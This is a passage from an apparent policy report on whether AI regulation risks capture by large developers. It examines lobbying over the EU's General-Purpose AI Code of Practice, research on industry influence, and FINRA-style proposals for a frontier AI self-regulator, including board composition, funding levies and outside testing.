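These workshops did not favour the largest developers over small ones, because European companies such as Mistral and SiloAI also took part. The final weeks may have been different. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. But a group of members of the European Parliament, in a letter quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, said that most developers had reportedly received the final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament. On the first account, the leading companies could object and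 prepare before their rivals did, while on the second, legislators and civil society were at a disadvantage.

The Commission also hired three consultancies to support the drafting, all with ties to large technology companies. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Centre for European Policy Studies charges corporate members, including those three companies, €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, and a summary can affect what a busy expert reads. But Corporate Europe Observatory does not show that they slanted any summaries, and a professor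 of public management it consulted said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

### Signatures as a bargaining tool

Developers also had power over the drafters because the code was voluntary, and it would look like a failure if the best-known companies refused to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies only enough to get their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

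A small developer could not use this tactic as well. The Commission would hardly have noticed if a start-up had stayed away, but a refusal by Google would have made news around the world. So voluntary rules give the most influence to the companies whose absence would be most embarrassing, even when every company has equal standing in the meetings.

The Commission can approve the code through an implementing act unless a qualified majority of member states objects. Approval would give the code general validity across the EU, whether or not companies have signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use this option as leverage, perhaps with a stricter text.

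### What changed between the drafts

The second draft separated the serious risks that developers had to address from a list of additional risks that they could consider. Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers arguing that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording, and the third draft made the change they wanted. Other parts of the code changed too:

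| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to address (second draft) | Optional (third draft), then partly restored through a wider duty to look for risks (final) | Developers, then to some extent rights groups |
| Performance indicators | Sample indicators (second draft) | None (third draft) | Developers |
| Copyright checks on other suppliers' data | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information (third draft) | Developers, at the expense of authors |
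| Model outputs that infringe copyright | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk (third draft) | Developers |
| Whistleblowers | Specific provisions | A promise not to retaliate and a reference to existing EU law (final) | Developers |
| Outside evaluation | Weaker default requirement (third draft) | Compulsory, with possible loopholes (final) | Outside evaluators and the public |

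Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the drafters permanently dropped performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, judged that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, though it welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to avoid independent assessment. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, credits the final text with requiring outside evaluation and treating effects on fundamental rights as possible systemic risks.

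The softer copyright rules benefited others besides companies. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the rights of people who use copyrighted works, welcomed the removal of a requirement to stop models from producing outputs too similar to existing works. But it objected to the weaker copyright transparency requirements.

Companies had asked for most of these changes, but the text might have become weaker even if Google and Microsoft had written nothing. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* reports the drafters' reason for downgrading fundamental rights. They argued that a developer cannot know every use of a general model, so the companies that put it to a particular use should answer for the consequences. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government was also pressing the Commission to soften the code. The Commission had also moved towards simpler rules and economic competitiveness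 since legislators passed the AI Act.

The drafters' reason did not satisfy rights groups. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, points out that the AI Act itself refers to international work that identifies harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks of these models. The drafters partly accepted the criticism. In the final text, the compulsory list covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but developers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

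The changes mostly reduced what every developer had to do, so they helped newcomers as well as leaders. Transparency may be an exception. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by a company that hosts open-weight models, raises the concern that weaker transparency requirements in the third draft would affect smaller organisations. A start-up that builds on a larger company's model depends on what that company discloses about it.

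### Strict about procedure, flexible about risk

While civil society groups called the code weak, industry groups called it too strict. Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous rules. Andrews reports that the trade association CCIA still found the final version too prescriptive and thought it went beyond the AI Act.

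Both complaints have some merit because they concern different parts of the code. Prović finds the code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary safety commitments because its templates, timelines and formal structures leave less room for interpretation. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The developer must decide this in advance, so it can't relax its standard just before a release. It has to publish a summary of its safety report only if the model could be riskier than others on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

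This combination could suit the leading companies. Templates and reports are largely fixed costs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already written safety policies similar to the frameworks the code requires. A company that reaches the frontier later has to write its own. The flexible part of the code also leaves room for a careless company of any size to accept too much risk.

Although the leaders' existing practices may have shaped the code, it probably still saves a newcomer money, because the AI Act applies with or without it. A small company that had only the act would have to pay lawyers to work out what "state-of-the-art" testing means, then persuade the AI Office that their reading was right. The code gives it a manual to follow, and it can also copy the structure of the leaders' published frameworks.

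### Who signed?

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies, including Anthropic, while another copy of the list has 28 names, including more small firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

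Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation. Neither copy of the list of signatories includes DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai or Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. So several of the companies whose cheaper models hold down the leaders' prices can't use the code's simpler route to compliance unless they sign. Their absence may reflect their business priorities or politics more than the code's content.

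The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. It gives them regular contact with the regulator after the drafting. A company that starts developing frontier models later will have had no part in the drafting, but it can sign the code and seek a place on the taskforce.

### What researchers have found about company influence

*Law Proofing the Future* draws on Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) to list three conditions that invite capture: fast-moving technology, developers' knowledge and developers' resources. All three affected the EU code. The pace of the technology was one reason to avoid the slow standards bodies, and the developers' knowledge was a reason to give them separate workshops. A member of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big technology companies had more policy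 staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about companies' influence on policy in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways companies might exert influence and said which mattered most. Besides agenda-setting and lobbying, interviewees raised companies' control over information, such as withholding details of a model's training, in nine of the 17 interviews. In seven, they raised status, meaning that officials defer to prominent executives and engineers.

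Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them doubted that regulation mattered as a barrier when a training run might cost a billion dollars. Another said AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date now that many businesses pay for AI. A former congressional staff member said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up.

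These are the opinions of a small group, some of whom the researchers found through personal referrals. The interviews took place before any of today's frontier AI laws applied, so they are better evidence of how companies exert influence than of what companies have achieved.

Safety research can also influence the law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that companies can write software that reduces their legal burdens. They distinguish technology that helps a company avoid existing rules from technology that helps it shape future ones. End-to-end encryption helps with avoidance because a messaging company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over to investigators. Safety evaluations, open model releases and alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) can shape future rules because companies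 can cite them as reasons to rely on voluntary standards.

Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 cited the "nascency" of AI evaluation as a reason to avoid overly prescriptive legislation in California. OpenAI had described evaluation as "nascent" the year before and asked governments to help it mature. The argument serves the companies' interests, but evaluation methods were in fact immature. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. Their examples show how a company could use safety work to delay regulation, but not how often this succeeds.

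Birhane and colleagues looked for influence in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances that fitted one of their patterns of capture. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and conduct that broke or stretched existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. Their method is more likely to detect public arguments than private ones, because journalists can report a speech more easily than a closed meeting.

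*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, examined public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, removed very short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical material.

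Organisations of every kind cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and ten of the 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. However, the number of sources in a comment does not show whether officials acted on it. Earlier research that they review found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. The EU's experience suggests that a company might put little effort into citing sources because it can make its case to the drafters in person.

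### When broad membership fails to balance power

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, shared rule-making among many groups before the EU tried it. It develops its policies with businesses, governments, engineers and ordinary users. In 2019 it proposed to remove the limit on price increases for addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. It received more than 3,000 comments, nearly all opposed. ICANN removed the limit anyway, arguing that this would bring the .org contract into line with those for newer domains.

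Later that year, the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the company that runs .org to an investment firm for more than $1 billion. ICANN's board refused consent in April 2020, shortly after California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged it to do so. Campaigners had opposed the sale for months, so the attorney general may not have been the only reason for the refusal. But in the earlier decision on prices, no official with legal power over ICANN had stepped in, and thousands of comments did not change the outcome.

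MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying such bodies, was more critical in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It reviewed 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, for industries such as palm oil and clothing. It found that companies had kept their power within these initiatives, that the workers and communities affected by the standards rarely had a place on the governing boards, and that monitoring was too weak to detect many abuses. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives could help build trust and share knowledge but could not replace regulation.

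The EU code has two advantages over those initiatives. Independent experts wrote it, so no company had a vote on the text, and the AI Act behind it carries fines. But it shares one of their main weaknesses, because participants with more staff and better access could make more use of the invitation to take part. Publishing the workshop minutes, giving civil society its own workshop in every round, or paying small organisations for their time could have narrowed this gap, and the experts could still have listened to developers.

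### Is AI regulation too weak or too exclusive?

The evidence on AI so far points mainly to lenient capture, meaning weakened rules. In the EU, lobbying papers show what companies wanted, and later drafts included much of it. This largely meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but not fully, because people disagree about whether the public lost, and because the American government and the Commission's own priorities pushed in the same direction. In the United States, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the technology industry fighting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

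There is much less evidence of exclusionary capture, which burdens rivals. In the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for fewer duties, not for duties that would burden smaller developers. The strongest evidence of exclusion is still OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023, which did not produce a licensing law. Researchers may have missed some exclusion, though. Neither Birhane and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues measured how much a rule burdened a company's rivals, and a firm that wanted to keep competitors out would be unlikely to say so in a lobbying paper.

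Weaker rules can also entrench the largest companies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* makes this argument about a proposal to let companies use sensitive personal data in AI if they have "appropriate" safeguards. It predicts that small firms will struggle to document what counts as appropriate, while dominant companies will process such data on a large scale. This is a forecast, but the reasoning also applies to the code of practice. Deleting a duty saves every developer money, but replacing a precise duty with "reasonable efforts", as the drafters did for copyright, saves the most for companies that can afford lawyers to argue about what is reasonable.

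## Can an industry-funded self-regulator stay independent of its largest members?

Companies could lobby the experts who wrote the EU's code of practice, but they had no vote on the text. They would have a vote in a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. In 2026 several AI executives proposed one for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board under an arrangement that dates back to a 1996 federal order, but in November 2026 FINRA asked permission to reverse it.

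### How FINRA works

A brokerage has little choice about joining FINRA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that FINRA can investigate its members, fine them and exclude them from the market. A member can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules. Industry fees, not money from Congress, pay for most of FINRA's work, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), so it has less reason to fine firms just to raise money.

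FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive, although FINRA's web page listed only 11 public seats in August 2026. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage. A nominating committee proposes them, and the board appoints them. If every seat is filled and every governor votes, the industry governors need two more votes to pass a measure.

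Seven of the ten industry seats on FINRA's board are assigned by firm size, with three for large firms, three for small firms and one for mid-sized firms, according to FINRA. The other three go to particular kinds of business. The seats for each size of firm date from 2007, when two regulators merged to form FINRA (SEC, 2016). A firm can vote only for candidates in its own size category, so large brokerages cannot choose small firms' representatives (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). An executive of a large brokerage can still chair the board. In July 2026, the board re-elected the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large brokerage, as chair (InvestmentNews, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

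The fall in the number of US brokerages since 2007 does not show that FINRA drove small firms out. Over the same period commissions fell sharply and many firms merged, and brokerages would have had to follow federal securities law whoever enforced it. A better test would compare closures among small brokerages with closures among similar businesses outside FINRA, such as investment advisers, which the SEC or the states regulate. FINRA's rules may well be the heavier burden. The chief executive of one financial technology company told The Daily Upside that firms would prefer to report directly to the SEC because it has fewer rules.

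### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the firms that traded on it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had not enforced some of its rules properly, and that Nasdaq's market makers, the firms that quote prices and trade with everyone else, had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order set 14 requirements, including substantial independent representation on the association's governing bodies.

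Critics say FINRA has been too lenient since then. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply properly. That would weaken the rules and also give large firms an advantage, because a fine that ignores revenue, like a fixed compliance cost, burdens the largest firms least, so only they can treat it as a running cost.

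FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities litigation, found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. This suggests leniency, but it is not evidence of favouritism towards large firms, because SLCG chose the 13 for their complaints, disciplinary records and ties to expelled firms, not their size.

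Critics also doubt that the public governors are as independent as their title implies. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, by an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that FINRA's mission to protect investors suffers if it appoints public governors who are too close to the industry. According to Financial Advisor's *PIABA Says Finra Governors Too Close To Member Firms*, FINRA replied that every governor must vote for the good of investors, industry and the market. That duty is not evidence of how governors vote.

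FINRA's November 2026 request would change the board much more directly. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. A 13-member board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, so the industry governors could pass any measure alone. On a 20-member board, the ten industry governors would need one more vote. Industry governors could also hold a majority on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

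FINRA argues that conditions have changed. It sold Nasdaq in 2006, which ended the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order, and its professional staff, not its members, now decide whether to bring enforcement cases. It also says an industry majority would give the board more expertise. The sale did remove a serious conflict, but brokerages still have an interest in lighter rules for themselves. The SEC had not approved the change by late November. It will have to decide whether FINRA can do without a public majority now that it no longer owns Nasdaq, or whether FINRA behaves better partly because it has one.

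### The plans for an AI version

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues for copying this model because AI developers face a collective action problem. Each developer gains from racing ahead, while the public and the other developers share the harm from an accident. Rules that bind every developer let each one take more care without losing ground to its rivals. An industry body could also hire people the government cannot. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Mark Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year.

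In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar standards body. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator under the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Thomas, a law graduate who had suggested such a body in April, then published the most detailed design.

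| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported in July | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government | SEC | New agency within the Commerce Department |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Majority independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones |
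| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Levy on companies that provide computing |
| Who sets the threshold | A federal standards institute or the FARO, after starting at 10^26 FLOP | The standards body, using benchmarks | Not reported | The supervisor, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duty | Published safety framework and annual audit | Review before release, voluntary at first | Undecided | Passing safety tests before use |

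Leaders of competing companies welcomed the plans. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. They may simply have wanted predictable rules. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, and OpenAI had changed a release at the government's request. But large firms often support rules that burden smaller competitors more, so their agreement does not show that the plans are fair to new entrants.

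By early December 2026, none of the plans had produced a regulator. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). In early September, the administration was still reportedly considering one (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). In late November, Jonathan Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described a federal policy that relies mostly on voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by AI companies. Bills that would impose mandatory duties had not become law.

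### Who would vote for the industry seats?

Thomas proposes that member companies elect the industry governors, instead of each company having its own seat. This is meant to stop a single large developer from pushing through a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the developer, since a governor who needs votes from several companies has to consider all of their interests.

FINRA can make elections work because it has many members. A regulator for frontier AI might have very few. According to Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, only OpenAI and xAI had trained models above 10^26 FLOP, so Google would not have qualified for membership in the regulator it proposed. Newer models have probably increased the number of companies that would qualify, but it will stay small for some time.

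With so few members, elections could hurt newcomers. Suppose five developers elect three governors, with a separate majority vote for each seat. Any three developers that agree can fill all three seats, leaving the other two unrepresented. If each developer had its own seat, a newcomer would have one vote in five. Thomas would allow founding companies their own seats for a transitional period, then switch to elections once membership passes a set number. That order protects the founders, but a company that joins just after the switch could have no representative.

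A better solution is to divide seats by firm size, as FINRA does. Congress could reserve one industry seat for developers below a certain revenue and let only them vote for it. Thomas wants start-ups that develop frontier models to be members so that somebody represents their interests, but membership alone gives them little protection if the largest companies can outvote them.

Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to meet the same rules as American ones but would have no vote. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American safety rules or examine an American model's hacking abilities, which is surely right. But much of the price pressure on American companies comes from cheap Chinese models, and those companies would help write the rules for these competitors. Thomas would have the supervisor, not the industry body, decide which open-weight models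 Americans may deploy. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which might give American users of Chinese models a voice.

### Would an independent majority hold?

An independent majority prevents the industry governors from passing a rule that suits only them, even if every company agrees. Thomas would also use it to resist a bloc of companies that own shares in each other, and a president who wants to use the regulator against a political opponent. The president is a concern because, Thomas explains, presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

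The method of choosing these governors weakens the protection. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate needs a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independent governors. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors could block any candidate they considered too critical. If they blocked every replacement for three departing independents, industry governors would outnumber independent ones five to four. FINRA's industry governors have no such veto because its public governors can outvote them on appointments.

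Thomas wants approval from both sides so that companies respect the independent governors. Letting the industry governors comment on candidates, or reject one or two before a deadline, would earn that respect with fewer drawbacks. A rule that independent governors stay until they are replaced would also remove the incentive to leave seats empty.

An independent majority also needs protection from later changes. FINRA's public majority rests on its own bylaws and on the 1996 order, and the SEC can approve changes to the bylaws and grant relief from the order. If Congress wrote an AI regulator's independent majority into law, members who wanted to remove it would have to persuade Congress, which is harder. The law would also be harder to correct if the arrangement worked badly.

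Even an independent board might see little of how the companies influence the rules. In Thomas's design, the technical staff draft rules and the board only approves them. Member companies would lend engineers to the drafting committees so that the staff keep up with the technology. Companies had the best access to the EU code's drafters at this same stage. A developer with thousands of employees can lend several engineers for a year, while a start-up with forty can hardly spare one. The regulator could pay the salaries of engineers from smaller companies and publish which company each drafter came from.

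Thomas expects the companies' rivalry to help enforcement because each will want the regulator to check the others. That pressure should make the regulator less lenient. But the same motive could lead a company to demand strict enforcement of whichever rule its smaller rivals find hardest to meet, the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described. In Thomas's proposal, enforcement staff would be separate from the staff who design the tests and would normally try to fix a problem before punishing anyone. Both measures would make it harder for a large company to use an inspection against a rival.

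### A supervisor that decides who is covered

The threshold determines which companies must pay for compliance and which can vote. If the members could change it, they might lower it to burden the companies just behind them, or word it to keep a competitor out of the decisions. Thomas therefore has the supervising agency set the threshold, with the industry body only advising. The agency could also designate as covered a company that had arranged its affairs to avoid the rules.

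This is a clear improvement on Google's plan, in which the FARO might write the test for its own membership, and on Hassabis's, in which the standards body certainly would. Hassabis exempts non-frontier models from start-ups and universities, but the body would decide which models count as frontier and regularly update the benchmarks. An independent board would limit abuse of that power, but it would still rely on the largest companies for much of its knowledge about benchmarks.

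Thomas's version also discourages the leaders from drawing in the companies behind them, because every American developer that the threshold covers gets a vote, and more voters would weaken the leaders' influence. The leaders would still gain from imposing costs on foreign developers, who would have no vote.

But the supervisor has to know enough to overrule the industry's advice. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Kahn reports that in 2026 the administration replaced its first choice of CAISI director because he had worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. The SEC has more experience supervising self-regulators, but Thomas points out that it cannot evaluate a model for biological or cyber risks. An understaffed agency will probably accept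 whatever threshold the companies recommend.

FINRA's history suggests that a capable supervisor tends to gain power over time. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC moved gradually from watching FINRA to making many of its decisions, and thinks some of that shift was justified because firms can hardly avoid FINRA's authority. On 20 November 2026 the SEC also proposed to take control of a trading database that 29 self-regulatory organisations own together, because their divided governance had made it hard to manage, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The largest members of an AI regulator could therefore lose influence. But if the regulator's rules came to depend on its supervisor, companies would have more reason to lobby the supervisor.

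### A levy on computing

If the leading developers paid for the regulator directly, they could threaten to cut its budget, and a flat membership fee would burden the smallest members most. Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, and expects them to pass the charge on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of computing spending. The minimum matters most for independence because it would prevent the industry from underfunding a regulator it disliked.

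A levy on computing would charge small developers far less than an equal split of the regulator's costs. Suppose the regulator needs $100 million a year, enough to pay 100 engineers. If five developers split the bill equally, each pays $20 million. That is 0.05% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill of about $40 billion, but 14% of the $141 million that a company of MiniMax's size spends on research computing. If the regulator instead charges a levy, and customers spend $200 billion a year on the computing it covers, the rate is 0.05%. Anthropic still pays $20 million, but the smaller company pays about $70,000.

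The levy would remove the entry cost almost completely, but it could leave a loophole. If it applied only to computing that one company sells to another, Google could train models on its own chips and in its own data centres without paying, while start-ups that rent computing would pay the levy on every hour. To close the loophole, regulators would have to value the computing that companies supply to themselves. This is difficult, but no harder than the similar estimates that tax authorities make for transfers within a company.

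The levy would also leave the regulator dependent on the industry as a whole. The largest cloud companies would collect the money, and several of them develop frontier models or own shares in companies that do. A fixed minimum rate would take away their control over the amount, but they could still lobby Congress to lower the rate.

### Who should pay for the standards?

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue that a well-chosen board cannot solve the problem of industry money. They compare an industry-funded AI regulator with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that FINRA's public governors can acquire new conflicts of interest after appointment, which they call "composition drift".

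Their solution divides the work among separate institutions:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe or adequately tested model.
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools.
- Non-profits, universities and government bodies would carry out the evaluations.

Companies would also have to commit to several years of funding and to giving access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups too.

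The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair. A company that disliked its rating could go to another agency, so agencies had a reason to be generous to win business. A developer could not switch regulators if there were only one and membership were compulsory. But the comparison fits well while participation is voluntary, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

Funding standards from outside the industry would close a route to influence that Thomas's levy leaves partly open, but it would be harder to achieve. Somebody else would have to pay for years of technical work, and Thomas thinks congressional funding is too unstable to rely on. The evaluators would also need engineers who could earn far more at the companies they were checking. Writing standards costs less than running tests, so outside funding might be realistic for standards even if companies had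 to pay for testing.

### Voluntary membership

FINRA's powers depend on compulsory membership, but Hassabis's version would start without it. Developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and the review would become mandatory once it had proved effective. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code, told Kahn that he understood the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. In his essay, Hassabis sets no date for the change and does not say who would decide whether the review had proved effective.

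A voluntary body's reputation would suffer if one of its largest members left, which gives those members the same power that Google and Meta had over the EU code. A small developer would lose more by staying out than by joining, since customers might take membership as a sign of quality. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would carry prestige. Companies without the label could lose business even though the rules exempted them, much as small vendors lost website customers to Google after Europe's privacy law.

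Thomas also suggests a temporary version. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers without breaking competition law. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that met the resulting standards. Thomas acknowledges that the first participants would gain an advantage in setting norms that would probably last, which could entrench them even though the plan is otherwise designed to prevent that. Congress could reduce the damage by making the early standards expire when the permanent body begins work, so that later members could vote on them.

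### Self-regulation and the rest of the law

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but argues that it must never be all of it. Steele also wants rules that do not lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. The 1996 case supports the argument against relying on self-regulation alone. The brokerages' association did not fix its failures by itself; the SEC, which had its own legal powers, investigated and imposed the remedy.

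Google proposes combining self-regulation with government oversight. In an interview published as Frazier and Walker (2026), *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that government agencies would continue to test models for the gravest risks. Existing law would cover ordinary uses of AI. But Google also wants the federal government to take the lead over the states on national security. If Congress created a FARO and overrode the state laws at the same time, the attorneys general of California and New York could no longer fine frontier developers for breaking those laws, and the FARO would face much less outside pressure.

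The choice of which subjects to regulate can also favour companies. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's FARO would concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are serious dangers, and a narrow task makes it harder for members to invent needless duties for their rivals. But Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Other regulators could cover those subjects, as long as Congress did not treat the new body as a reason to neglect them.

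In the same interview, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, asked Walker whether the plan was another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker agreed that the designers should learn from the boards and incentives of earlier bodies, but did not name a safeguard against the largest members. Google's paper also does not specify how many directors would be independent.

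### What the Constitution allows

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, a self-regulator's rules cannot take effect until a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. Giving the industry body sole power to enforce the rules would raise the same legal problem.

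Frazier discusses these barriers in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He takes seriously the argument that power should be delegated to private experts because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But he considers it incomplete, since earlier forms of audited self-regulation failed in recurring ways and met constitutional barriers that their supporters may not fully acknowledge.

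These limits help newcomers in that the largest members cannot impose a rule on everybody else without a government agency's approval. Thomas would also let the supervisor write a rule if the industry failed to. But the agency's leaders answer to the president, and a company that failed to win over the board could lobby the White House instead. To prevent this, Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules, require public comment and written reasons, and allow companies to challenge its decisions in court. Public comment and written reasons cost a small developer nothing. A lawsuit is less useful to it, because a frontier model can be out of date long before a court decides.

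## Can outside testing be required without shutting out smaller developers?

Nobody has yet created a self-regulator for frontier AI, but six companies have promised to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

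- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

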